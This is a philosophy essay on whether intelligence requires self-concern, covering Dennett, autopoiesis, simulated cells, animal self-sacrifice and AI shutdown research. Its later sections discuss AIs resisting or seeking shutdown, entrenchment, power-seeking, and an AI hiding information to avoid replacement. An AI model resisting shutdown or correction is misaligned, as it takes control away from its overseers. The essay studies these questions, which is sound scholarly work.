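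Each further person needs a weight too. Suppose an action would relieve Anna by 20 and make Ben worse off by 30. If both have a weight of 1, the total rises by 10 and the robot does not act. If Ben's weight is one half, the total falls by 5 and the robot acts. Somebody would also have to decide whether animals and people not yet born count.

Being vulnerable doesn't determine any of these numbers. Two robots with the same soft skin and the same need for electricity could give completely different weights to others' feelings. A robot might learn to look after the people who repair it, but this would give it no reason to care about anybody else, or about the same people once it could repair itself. Empathy can narrow a machine's goals a great deal, but only after something has settled whose feelings count and whether they count positively or negatively. If a designer settles this, it is another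 of the choices that designers have, according to the reply.

The robot might also find ways to feel better that are easier than helping. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) discusses a well-known example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when its sensors detect no mess, and so turns off its camera. A robot that felt bad whenever it saw somebody suffering could likewise learn to look away.

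### A wider self

Kiefer expects failures like the cleaning robot's in digital systems because they have no motivation of their own. In a living thing, thought is inseparable from the body's physical processes, so the mind can't outlast the body. Kiefer illustrates self-driven activity with a fire. Someone has to arrange the wood and light it, but then it draws in air and spreads by itself.

Kiefer sees motivation as a search for variety within constraints, so on this account agency is not essentially a drive to preserve oneself above all else, at least if "oneself" is understood narrowly. One version of this idea is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. An agent with four actions that reliably lead to four different results has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it is locked in a room where all four actions have the same result, its empowerment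 is zero.

A drive for empowerment would be a goal in its own right, and it would sometimes conflict with survival, since an agent may be safest in a locked room, where it has few options. But the drive doesn't specify what an agent should do with its options. Kiefer notes that active inference, another theory of motivation, can be understood as empowerment plus a constraint that specifies which states the agent prefers. That constraint would contain most of what people usually mean by an agent's goals.

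Kiefer hopes that openness to change may be enough of a basis for moral agency, and finds support for this in many philosophical and religious traditions. If the self has no fixed boundary, an agent could come to treat other people's good as part of its own. The difficulty, as with empathy, is that this wider self can include all of humanity, only one nation, or a factory and its paperclips. A soldier who identifies with his country, for example, may die for it willingly and show no mercy to anyone outside it.

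Kiefer thinks that others can influence the values of genuine agents. Kiefer argues that trying to instill values in an AI makes sense only if the AI can value things, and that this could be done through its initial design or through the means people use with one another, such as culture and education. Jonas and Di Paolo might accept culture and education more readily than design, since a teacher doesn't have to install a goal directly.

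## Whether the origin of a need settles its content

Jaeger's complaint that a machine's goals come from outside seems to apply to people too, since natural selection gave them most of their needs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks this puts people in the same position as a robot.

### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and can do so only by lying unconscious in a hibernation capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection the whole time. The sleeper's descendants may lose interest in maintaining it, so somebody has to build a system that can do the job alone. A fixed installation with plenty of water and sunlight might work, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a freeway there. The alternative is a giant robot that carries the capsule inside it. Dennett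 compares this to the difference between plants and animals, which is roughly the same.

The sleeper can't give orders, so the robot has to make its own plans. It must find fuel, anticipate danger and deal with other people's robots, which may be competitors or allies. It will work out subsidiary goals, some of which could take a century and some of which may be mistakes. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for a different one.

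Dennett's main subject is meaning. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and John Searle hold that an artifact's internal states mean something only because of how people use the artifact. Dennett's example is a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. If somebody moves it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight and size, the machine works as before, but accepting an American quarter is now a mistake. What counts as a mistake depends on the machine's users. If this is true of all artifacts, the robot only seems to have purposes of its own, however well it plans.

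Dennett replies that the same reasoning applies to people. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, he describes organisms as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's purposes merely derive from its owner's, then human purposes merely derive from those of genes, which have no minds and so no real purposes. In the later *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed this argument as too radical, even though the biology behind it is uncontroversial.

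Dennett can accept that human purposes derive from something else, because he thinks all purposes do. His argument is more awkward for people who think that organisms have real concerns and robots don't. If a robot isn't really concerned about its fuel because an engineer made it seek fuel, then a person isn't really concerned about food, because evolution made people seek food. The objection to the orthogonality thesis would then fail, because it takes organisms as its model of self-concern.

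### Differences between a designer and evolution

Dennett agrees that an engineer has foresight and natural selection has none. A critic could use this difference to argue that the robot's need for fuel belongs to the sleeper, who wanted the robot to have it. A person's hunger would still belong to the person, because natural selection has no wants and there is nobody else the hunger could belong to.

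This answer makes too much depend on the past. If a laboratory assembled a fox, molecule by molecule, that was exactly like a wild one, the two would starve at the same rate and hunt with the same urgency. It would be very odd to say that only the wild fox's hunger was its own. Many people have also believed that a god designed human beings for definite purposes, and if they were right, our hunger would still be our own.

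The philosopher Fred Dretske suggested to Dennett that an artifact could acquire meanings of its own through learning but couldn't have any when new. Applied to needs, this would mean that the robot's concerns become its own as experience shapes them. But the suggestion leaves out what an animal has from birth. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it has learned anything, and a newborn baby is hungry before its first meal. Dretske was willing to say that there are no innate concepts or beliefs, but it is much harder to say that a newborn's hunger isn't its own yet.

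Dennett's robot also shows that the origin of a purpose determines little about its content. The sleeper designed the robot to keep one person alive, but it may end up serving another robot's mission or destroying itself. Similarly, natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but Dennett says they can learn to ignore this and work out a highest good of their own.

### Needs that depend on present organization

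Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, distinguish organisms from thermostats by how they work now rather than by their history, much as López-Díaz and Gershenson do. For Mossio and Bich, an organism's norms are its conditions of existence, meaning what must happen now for it to continue existing. On this view, a fox ought to eat because it will soon die if it doesn't.

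Mossio and Bich then have to explain which systems count, because many natural processes keep themselves going in some sense. In the water cycle, rain feeds rivers and lakes, and their water evaporates to form clouds that produce more rain. Mossio and Bich deny that this cycle has a purpose, and they explain why with the idea of a constraint, a structure that channels a process and comes through it unchanged. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction and is still there afterward. The slope of the ground is also a constraint because it directs the river, but the water cycle doesn't produce the slope. In an organism, the constraints maintain one another, as the heart and lungs do. Mossio and Bich call this closure, and they think it gives a system a goal of its own.

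The account also explains why the drink machine's owners are free to decide what counts as a mistake: the machine goes on existing whichever coins it accepts. By contrast, nobody can decide that a blood glucose level of 0.02 per cent is fine for a person, because the person's tissues would starve.

Mossio and Bich criticize cybernetics for ignoring the difference between a range that a designer picked and one that the system's existence depends on. The clip robot's target fails their test because the robot would last just as long with no clips. The target would pass if the robot's existence depended on the clips, even if a designer had arranged that dependence.

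So the answer that protects human hunger from Dennett's argument also applies to any machine that maintains itself in the right way, whoever built it. Mossio and Bich accept this, writing that if closure were found outside biology, they would have to recognize purposes there too. They consider this very unlikely, since closure seems to require complex chemistry, and a system with closure would already be "at the edge" of biology. But that is a prediction about materials, so it applies equally to a system that formed by itself and to one made in a laboratory.

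Bich (2024) has since argued in *Organisational teleology 2.0* that closure is not enough. Closure might be too easy to achieve, since on some interpretations even a whirlpool helps to maintain itself. It also leaves out regulation. A cell doesn't make all its proteins all the time, and certain enzymes switch others on or off in response to signals. Bich thinks a system actively pursues goals only if it can control itself in this way. Bich still says that artifacts have goals only for their designers or users, because an artifact's goal is normally something other than its own existence. That reason doesn't apply to an artifact that maintains itself.

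Self-maintenance may also not guarantee that anyone benefits from it. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that some lifeless chemical reactions fit the definition of autopoiesis, and that closure doesn't establish whom the activity benefits. García-Valdecasas prefers a theory in which several self-organizing processes stop one another from destroying the conditions they all depend on. If this is right, fewer systems have needs than Mossio and Bich suppose. But the extra requirement is again about how a system works, so a designed system could meet it.

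### A robot that replaces its own parts

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, Schwitzgebel (2026) sketches a solar-powered robot that might qualify and needs only fairly ordinary engineering. It moves toward light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if it loses power. When it finds a fault in its left leg, for example, it orders a new part, checks that the part is compatible and installs it. It has three processors, so two can carry on while it replaces the third. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming in through cracks.

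Schwitzgebel argues that autopoiesis depends on how a system functions, and that nothing in the concept seems to require biological materials. He is responding to people who argue that AI could not be conscious because AI systems are not autopoietic.

One weakness of the sketch is that the robot buys its legs, whereas people grow theirs. Schwitzgebel replies that people also depend on things their bodies can't make, such as vitamins and some amino acids. They do, but to a much smaller degree. A human body builds muscle and bone from small molecules, while a factory does nearly all the work of producing the robot's leg. The robot also only partly meets Jonas's complaint that a torpedo exists just as well when it is lying in a rack. Without power the robot comes apart, but its modules could lie in a rack for a year before somebody put them back together. Schwitzgebel imagines another version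 that seems closer to an organism, because it lives in acid and constantly has to renew its shell with lacquer from a bag.

Schwitzgebel even thinks one could argue that an ordinary desktop computer is autopoietic, since it repels viruses and sometimes gets its owner to install new parts. If so, autopoiesis is surely not enough to make a system care whether it survives. A critic can reasonably ask for more, perhaps a robot that makes its own parts out of sand and ore. But this requirement still concerns what the robot does, and engineers could try to meet it.

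### A simulated cell without a food sensor

If designed systems could have needs of their own, we still have to explain what determines what they need. A computer model of bacteria provides an unusually clear answer. Many bacteria swim toward some chemicals and away from others, a behavior called chemotaxis. In the 1960s, Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals that it can't use as food, and most researchers concluded that its sensors guide it independently of its metabolism. In later experiments, some bacteria lost their attraction to a chemical when they could no longer metabolize it.

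Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated a cell with no food sensors. It contains a catalyst that makes more of itself from two resources, one for matter and one for energy, and gradually breaks down. At any moment the cell either swims straight ahead or tumbles, turning in place to face a random direction. The more catalyst it contains, the more likely it is to tumble. A starving cell therefore wanders, while a well-fed one tumbles so often that it hardly moves from where it is.

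When Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square, the cells gathered where the resources were richest. If a second usable food was available everywhere, they no longer gathered around the first. In another experiment, two corners each held a different food, and halfway through, the experimenters added a chemical that stopped the cells from using one of them. The cells left that corner but kept gathering in the other. They also moved away from a substance that poisoned their metabolism, although they could detect it only by its effects.

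A cell's history also affected what attracted it. One food was useless to cells that lacked a certain ingredient, and it attracted them only after they had wandered through a strip where they could pick up that ingredient. Finally, Egbert and colleagues spread two resources and a poison across the square in different patterns. The cells settled where the overall mixture suited their metabolism, rather than where either resource was most plentiful.

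Unlike the clip robot, this cell stores no target, and a chemical attracts it only when it can use that chemical. So the cell's needs seem intrinsic, at least in outline, though nothing in a simulation really starves. Yet Egbert and colleagues chose the whole chemistry, and they set the reaction energies by hand, partly to "display the phenomena of interest".

Egbert and colleagues also chose the link between metabolism and movement. If they had made the cells tumble when the catalyst was scarce and swim when it was plentiful, the same metabolism would have produced cells that swam away from food and lingered where they starved. So even in a system this simple, what the cell needs doesn't by itself determine what it seeks. They also note that a simpler reaction, in which no substance makes more of itself, would produce much of the same behavior, so the behavior doesn't prove that the cell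 maintains itself.

A designer who wanted cells to survive in more varied conditions would probably add sensors. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that simple responses to metabolism alone fail to prolong a cell's life in some situations, and simple responses to the environment alone fail in others. A basic switch was enough to combine the two. But once a cell has sensors, its designer can also make it seek things it doesn't need.

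### Choosing needs by choosing a body

Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, use an even simpler cell, for which it is possible to calculate a need from the chemistry. The cell contains an amount A of catalyst, and the concentration of food is F. The amount of catalyst changes at the rate

*f*FA²/2 − *b*A³/6 − *d*A

Here *f* is the rate constant for turning food into more catalyst, *b* is the constant for the reverse reaction, and *d* is the constant for the breakdown of the catalyst. The cell can last only if A can hold steady somewhere above zero. Setting the whole expression to zero and dividing by A leaves a quadratic equation, which has a solution only if F is at least

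(2/*f*) × √(2*bd*/3)

Barandiaran and Egbert set *f* and *d* to 1 and *b* to 0.45, which makes the minimum concentration about 1.1. If the concentration stays below this, the cell dies however much catalyst it starts with. At a concentration of 1.4, the cell survives if it starts with more than 1.76 units of catalyst, and the amount of catalyst then settles at 7.57 units.

The minimum of 1.1 is a fact about what would happen to the cell with less food, which is why Barandiaran and Egbert describe norms as "virtual". Nobody typed it in and no part of the cell stores it, so the need is not open to Di Paolo and Iizuka's criticism of goals that sit in a separate module and direct everything else.

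A modeler can still control the minimum precisely. Doubling *f* cuts it to about 0.55. Doubling *d* raises it to about 1.55, so that a concentration of 1.4, which used to be enough, now kills every cell. To get a minimum of 0.5, a modeler could work backward from the formula and set *f* to about 2.19. Whoever chooses the cell's chemistry indirectly chooses its needs, and in this case can do so as exactly as by entering the minimum directly.

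Real bodies would give designers much less control. Even a bacterium has hundreds of interacting chemicals, so nobody could work out its needs from a short formula. Needs can also change. Barandiaran and Egbert mention that animals can build up a tolerance to a poisonous environment that would have killed them if they had entered it suddenly. A designer might therefore know what a system needs at first but not what it will need a year later.

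Designers can't choose just any need, either. A self-maintaining body always needs energy, and most of its other needs are for things it uses up or builds itself from. A robot that ran on paperclips would need them, but it would also destroy them. A designer who wanted a machine with an intrinsic need to *make* paperclips could build its body out of them. Suppose the body contains 10,000 clips and 1 per cent rust through every day. The machine then has to make 100 clips a day or it will eventually fall apart. If the rest of the machine maintained itself too, Mossio and Bich would have to count this need as the machine's own, just like a fox's need for food. But the need would give the machine no reason to make more than 100 clips a day.

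### Goals beyond the body's needs

Barrett's point that viability only rules things out also applies to designed bodies. A modeler could make Barandiaran and Egbert's well-fed cells swim in circles, or toward a lamp, without changing how much food they need. Likewise, two people could order identical copies of Dennett's robot, with the same need for fuel and vulnerability to rust, and have one guard a sleeper and the other a pile of paperclips.

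If people can have goals of their own that don't maintain their bodies, such as collecting stamps, then critics can't deny that guarding the pile of paperclips is the second robot's own goal merely because it doesn't keep the robot running. Mossio and Bich's account seems to support the critics, since it derives norms only from self-maintenance, but by that test stamp collecting wouldn't be a stamp collector's own goal either. Critics would have to show that guarding the pile conflicts with what the robot needs to survive.

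## How many goals a need to survive rules out

A robot that guards a pile of paperclips may have to choose between saving the pile and saving itself, for example in a fire. Knowing that the robot has self-concern isn't enough to predict what it will do, because it might care about its survival a little or a lot, and it could weigh survival against the pile in several ways.

### Four ways to combine survival with another goal

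Suppose the robot has some other goal, G, and can estimate two things about each plan: its chance of surviving and how well it will do at G. It could use any of these rules to choose:

- Survival alone. The robot takes the plan with the best chance of survival and ignores G. This is how Bruiger's genuine agents would choose.
- Strict priority for survival. The robot takes the plan with the best chance of survival and considers G only to break ties.
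- A minimum chance of survival. The robot rejects every plan that falls below the minimum, then takes whichever remaining plan is best for G.
- A weighted sum. The robot adds its score for G to a multiple of its chance of survival and takes the plan with the highest total.

The table shows the robot's four plans for the day. The last two columns give the weighted sum, which is the task score + *w* × 100 × the chance of survival.

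| Plan | Chance of survival | Task score | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.99 | 0 | 49.5 | 198 |
| Steady work | 0.95 | 50 | 97.5 | 240 |
| Overwork | 0.60 | 80 | 110 | 200 |
| Self-sacrifice | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Survival alone and strict priority both make the robot idle. With a minimum of 0.9, its only options are idling and steady work, and it chooses steady work. With a weighted sum, it overworks if *w* is 0.5 and works steadily if *w* is 2. A robot with no self-concern has a *w* of 0 and sacrifices itself.

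The robot stops working altogether only if it cares about survival a great deal. It sacrifices itself if *w* is below a third, overworks if *w* is between a third and about 0.86, works steadily from there up to 12.5, and idles above that. Similarly, the minimum has to be higher than 0.95 before the robot gives up steady work.

These results don't depend on the task. The robot would make the same choices whether the scores measured paperclips, cured patients or counted grains of sand. In practice, changing the task would usually change the numbers. A firefighting robot, for instance, might have no safe plan with a high score. Self-concern would then limit how many fires it put out, but it could still value putting out fires as an end in itself.

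A robot with a *w* of 0.1 sacrifices itself in the example, but it still values its survival. Given two plans that each score 100, it would prefer one with an even chance of surviving to one with no chance. People who die for their children don't lack self-concern, so it would be odd to say that the robot does. A critic who wants the robot to protect itself more reliably should ask for a minimum chance of survival instead of a larger weight, because even with a *w* of 2, survival is worth at most 200 points, and a suicidal plan that scored 250 would still beat steady work.

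### Satisfying a need and maximizing it

A robot that gives survival strict priority would behave almost exactly like one that cared about nothing else. G would affect its choices only between equally safe plans. For example, it would sort screws rather than idle if sorting added no risk. But plans are hardly ever exactly equally safe. The robot could nearly always check another lock or charge another spare battery, and if this improved its chance of survival by one in a billion, it would have to do so before sorting any screws.

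Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses the reverse arrangement, in which the AI's primary goal is its own shutdown and it has a useful secondary goal in case it can't achieve the first. Conitzer would make shutdown hard enough to reach that the AI normally works on the secondary goal, but worries that the AI might first make major changes to the world so that its plan for shutting down could not fail. As long as the AI can do anything to improve its chances of shutdown, the ranking gives it no reason to work on anything else.

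A minimum avoids this problem, because once a plan is safe enough, the robot has no reason to make it safer. Sims's definition of self-concern and the drive formula also describe needs that a system can fully satisfy.

However, an agent can pursue even a limited goal endlessly. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, imagine an AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips and tries to maximize its chance of success. After making a million, it might be 99.999 per cent sure that it had succeeded, but it could still become slightly surer by making more. They call this behavior entrenchment. A need to survive could lead to the same behavior. Suppose a robot needs at least 20 units of charge. If it tries to maximize the probability that it has them, it will go on collecting batteries forever, but if it accepts a probability of 0.9, it can get on with G. So a limited need leaves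 room for G only if the robot also stops trying to make certain that it has met the need.

### Which goals are left out

A requirement of self-concern seems to rule out two things: indifference to the AI's own survival, and goals that require the AI to stop existing, such as a world without machines. A goal that merely endangers the AI would still be possible, because the AI could pursue it cautiously.

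Even the first exclusion depends on how the system combines its goals. With a weighted sum, an AI that valued its survival at 200 points and a world without machines at 1,000 would have some self-concern and still destroy itself. With a minimum, it could want a world without machines but would never destroy itself to bring one about. To exclude such a goal altogether, a critic has to say that self-concern must always take priority, or that a goal an agent will never fully act on isn't really one of its goals.

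How many goals a need to survive rules out depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose the world could end up with a warehouse of paperclips, a hospital of cured patients or a beach with every grain of sand counted, and in each case the robot either survives or doesn't. The robot could rank these six outcomes in 720 ways without ties. If it must rank surviving above not surviving in each of the three cases, only 90 rankings remain, an eighth of the total. With ten cases instead of three, only about one in a thousand would remain.

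In the 90 remaining rankings, the robot can still put paperclips, patients and sand in any order. Each of the six possible orders among the outcomes in which it survives appears 15 times. Under strict priority, where every outcome with the robot is better than every outcome without it, 36 rankings remain, and each order appears six times. The robot is indifferent between the three only if it cares about nothing but survival. Both the 90 rankings and the 36 therefore include some that put paperclips above patients, which someone might worry an AI would do.

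Most of the excluded rankings belong to agents that would want to survive in some circumstances but not in others, such as a person who would rather die than outlive their child. If intelligence required a self-concern that ruled out this preference, some people would not be genuinely intelligent, so the requirement is probably weaker than the one in this calculation.

Bostrom's phrase "more or less any final goal" may already exclude some of the goals that a need to survive would rule out. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) assume that his exceptions are paradoxical goals, such as ones that imply reducing the agent's own intelligence. A goal of ending oneself arguably belongs with these, because an agent that achieves it has no intelligence left. But indifference to survival is not paradoxical. An agent could want to calculate pi and have no further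 wish to exist, and Bostrom would have to amend his thesis to exclude it.

Müller and Cannon also object that an agent with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. If they are right, a paperclip maximizer might give up paperclips because it reflected on that goal, not because it needed to survive.

### An AI that wants to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown, a goal that self-concern seems to exclude. The designers would put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them once the AI had done something useful.

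For example, developers could build an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If they were worried about hacking, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code. As long as the AI couldn't break the code, it would do its work to earn access to the button. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down instead of attacking anybody. If the developers were worried about internet access, they could put the shutdown instructions on a website, where the AI could find them if it got online.

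An AI like this would need to plan well, especially if it ever broke the code. Someone who thinks intelligence requires self-concern would still have to deny that it was genuinely intelligent.

The exclusion limits what such machines could do less than one might expect. Goldstein and Robinson point out that their method works for almost any task, because the task is only a means to shutdown. Armstrong's machine with a monitor achieves the same thing by threatening a part that wants to survive. Designers can therefore get an agent to make paperclips by promising or threatening to end it, depending on what it wants, even if it doesn't value paperclips for their own sake.

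Even an AI that seeks shutdown might protect itself. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish permanent from temporary shutdown. An AI that wanted only temporary shutdown might first set up defenses so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. This would be especially likely if it had a secondary goal, such as making paperclips, because it could not pursue that goal after a permanent shutdown.

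### Survival as a means

Requiring intelligent agents to value survival for its own sake may change little about what they do if most of them would protect themselves anyway. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that they would, because staying switched on helps with most goals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) gives the example of a chess computer whose only goal is to win, which would still have a reason to stay on until the end of the game.

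The robot with four plans had no such reason, because the example covered only one day. Suppose it has the same choice every morning for 30 days, as long as it survives, and keeps each day's score even if it doesn't survive that day. It cares only about its total score. On the last day, it sacrifices itself for 100 points. On the day before, steady work earns 50 points and a 95 per cent chance of 100 more, for an average of 145. Overwork averages 140, and immediate self-sacrifice earns 100. Similar calculations favor steady work on every earlier day. A robot that requires at least a 90 per cent chance of surviving each day also works steadily, so the two robots behave differently only on the thirtieth day.

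They behave very differently if somebody replaces each destroyed robot overnight with an identical one. The robot that cares only about the total score can then earn 100 points a day by sacrificing itself daily. Bostrom makes a related point about software agents, which can copy themselves or switch bodies. Preserving one particular body or program may matter little to them, but preserving their final goals usually matters a lot. A requirement of self-concern would change such agents' behavior more, unless they regarded their copies as themselves, in which case losing one copy might matter very little to them.

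In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to make the general idea precise by considering agents with randomly generated final goals. For example, suppose one option leads to shutdown and the other lets the agent choose among nine other outcomes. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, the agent has a nine in ten chance of wanting to stay on.

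Tarsney finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim always helps predict behavior. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that neither the main informal argument nor the existing theorems support a version of the instrumental convergence thesis strong enough to justify fears about power-seeking AI. The claim that staying switched on usually helps an agent is much more modest.

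Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that even this claim shows that agents will resist shutdown. An agent may have many final goals, and survival could help with some of them and hinder others. For example, an AI might want to finish a bridge and to respect people's wishes. If the people in charge ask it to shut down, the first goal gives it a reason to refuse and the second a reason to comply. Nobody can predict what it will do without knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent with those goals might accept shutdown if it was about to cause one.

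Self-concern matters more in practice if survival isn't reliably useful as a means to other goals. An agent that values survival for its own sake may then behave quite differently from one that doesn't. Thorstad objects that the usual argument for shutdown resistance lacks assumptions about what agents' goals are and how much weight each one has. A designer who gave an AI a strong desire to survive for its own sake would make such an assumption true of that AI.

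Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that leads to the best behavior in the situations it met in training. If one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the rewards for shutdown and for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a function that favors staying on, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. If there are many such states, most of the functions will favor staying on.

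In reply, Thorstad argues that training also affects what agents do in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. This seems right, and it is a reason not to take the count of 720 rankings too seriously, because ruling out seven-eighths of the possible rankings doesn't mean ruling out seven-eighths of the agents anyone is likely to build.

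### Building an agent that is indifferent to survival

Some researchers want to build agents that are indifferent to their own survival. Mao (2026) argues in *Existential Indifference* that a superintelligent AI must have this indifference to be aligned, meaning that its aims fit with human ones. On Mao's view, a safe superintelligence must therefore lack the self-concern that Sims and others consider essential to intelligence.

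Mao's definition compares two states of the world, s and s′, that are the same except that the agent is running in one and not in the other. *U* is the value that the agent puts on a state, and *G* is how well the state achieves its final goal. The agent is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

*U*(s) − *U*(s′) = *G*(s) − *G*(s′)

An indifferent agent prefers to be running only as far as this serves its goal. If *U* were the task score plus 200 points for surviving, the two sides of the equation would differ by 200, so the agent would not be indifferent. The definition works only if *G* leaves out the agent's own survival, because otherwise an agent could have survival as its final goal and still satisfy the equation.

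In Mao's main example, an AI has spent five years preserving and expanding human knowledge. If it had the usual instrumental reasons to survive, it might hide information that would make it easier to replace, whereas an existentially indifferent AI would help a better successor take over. But Mao accepts that even the indifferent AI might resist a shutdown that would set back human knowledge, so an agent can satisfy the definition and still try to survive as a means to its goal.

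To prevent this, Mao suggests forbidding the AI to include its own continued existence in its planning, but concedes that a capable AI might get around the ban by thinking about "task continuity" instead. This is a serious problem because an agent can hardly plan a month's work without assuming that something will be there to do it. If the AI valued its indifference to survival, it might also come to protect that indifference, so Mao wants the indifference to be part of the AI's design and not one of its goals.

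Mao also fine-tuned a small language model on 500 artificial passages that expressed acceptance of impermanence. Afterward, the model's descriptions of itself contained less language about its future and goals. One score for attachment to goals fell from 0.95 to 0.71. However, the same score fell to 0.82 when Mao trained the model on passages about wanting to persist, so it seems to be a poor measure of attachment. Mao doesn't claim that the fine-tuned model is indifferent to its survival.

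Thornley (2024) gives a more general reason to expect indifference to be difficult. *The shutdown problem* proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to get their shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed. As Thorstad explains one of the theorems, an agent will stop people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. Only an agent with no preference would do neither, and a slight improvement in either prospect would give it a preference.

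Thorstad replies that preferences can depend on what other people ask for. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but prefers to drop them when told to. An agent with self-concern could likewise prefer to stay on in general, but prefer to shut down when seriously asked. The request also gives it evidence that something may go badly wrong if it continues. So a designer who builds in self-concern may still be able to make an AI that accepts shutdown.

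Some simple agents are already close to indifferent about how long they last. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on a grid without favoring longer or shorter runs. In Thorstad's example, the grid has two coins and a run lasts two moves, but the agent can step on a button to get three more moves. An ordinary learning agent often presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained to be neutral splits its choices evenly between short and long runs, so it collects fewer coins on average. It would still take the short run half the time even if the extra moves led to a thousand coins.

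The neutral agent does badly because it won't extend its run even to get coins. An agent that wanted coins and put no value on survival for its own sake would press the button, so the neutral agent's poor result doesn't show that intelligence suffers without self-concern.

### An agent whose attitude to death depends on a constant

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter study versions of AIXI, the idealized agent in Armstrong's argument. They define death as the point at which the agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. They prove that, for such an agent, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state of zero reward.

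Subtracting a constant from every reward can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. Suppose the agent expects ten more steps of life with a reward of 0.6 at each, with no discounting. Life is worth 6 and death is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the same life is worth −4 and death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. In general, Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows how its environment works will avoid certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative, because death is then the worst possible outcome, and will seek it if they are always negative, because death is then the best.

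Subtracting a constant doesn't change how the agent ranks different lives of the same length. A second life with a reward of 0.3 at each step is worth 3 before the change and −7 after it, so it is worse than the first life both times. The designer can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one without changing which activities it prefers while alive. The designer could also make a suicidal agent want to live without giving it a different task.

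The result depends on the reward for death staying at zero while the other rewards shift. If a designer put death into the model explicitly and shifted its reward along with the rest, the agent's behavior would not change. Martin and colleagues also warn that real agents may behave differently from these idealized ones. Jonas would presumably deny that either agent has any real concern about death.

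They also found that wanting to survive is not enough to make an agent good at judging danger. AIXI learns about its environment from experience, and it never experiences its own death. Each time it survives a danger, it becomes more confident that its surroundings are safe. Suppose an agent initially thinks it equally likely that its surroundings are perfectly safe or that they give it a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it will put the probability that they are dangerous at only about 11 per cent, even if they are. A robot that required a 0.9 chance of survival could make the same mistake about overwork. After enough lucky days, it might rate its chance of surviving at 0.95 when the true figure was still 0.60.

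## What animals, robots and language models show

If a need to survive determined what a system valued, systems with similar needs would pursue similar goals. Animals are the natural test, because everyone in this dispute agrees that organisms have self-concern if anything does. It is more doubtful that robots and language models have it, but researchers can change one thing about them at a time and observe the effect.

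### Animals that destroy themselves

Some *Colobopsis* ants in Southeast Asia sacrifice themselves in fights. A worker grappling with an enemy contracts its abdomen until its body wall bursts, covering both insects in a sticky, toxic fluid. The defense works only because the worker's body ruptures. In the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus*, a few workers stay outside each evening to finish hiding the nest entrance with sand, and most of them die overnight. Honeybees are a weaker example of self-sacrifice. A worker that stings a person dies because its barbed sting catches in the skin and tears out of its body, but bees usually survive stinging other insects and probably can't foresee the difference.

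In other respects these ants look after themselves by eating, grooming and avoiding many dangers, so they seem to meet Sims's definition of self-concern. If defending the nest is one of an ant's goals, survival isn't its only goal, and self-concern doesn't rule out goals that require the ant's immediate death.

Jonas found concern even in bacteria, and Bruiger's only examples of true agents are organisms, so neither is in a good position to doubt that ants have goals at all, though the doubt itself is fair.

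Other animals breed once and die. Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to fresh water, use up their own muscle swimming upstream, spawn and die soon afterward. Male antechinuses, mouse-sized Australian marsupials, mate for a few weeks with stress hormone levels so high that their immune systems fail. These deaths may just result from the physical strain of breeding, in which case they are little evidence of what the animals pursue.

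In many octopus species, a female stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. In the 1970s, the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, two small organs between the eyes, from females that had already laid eggs. They abandoned the eggs, began to feed again and lived much longer.

The octopus needed food both before and after the operation, but the glands affected whether she ate. So even in a living animal, the body's needs don't settle whether the animal tries to meet them. The same is true of the simulated cell, whose makers chose the link between its metabolism and its movement. The octopus case fits the view that survival is one goal among several. It also gives the reply some support, because Wodinsky changed what the animals pursued without redesigning their needs.

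### People who die for a cause

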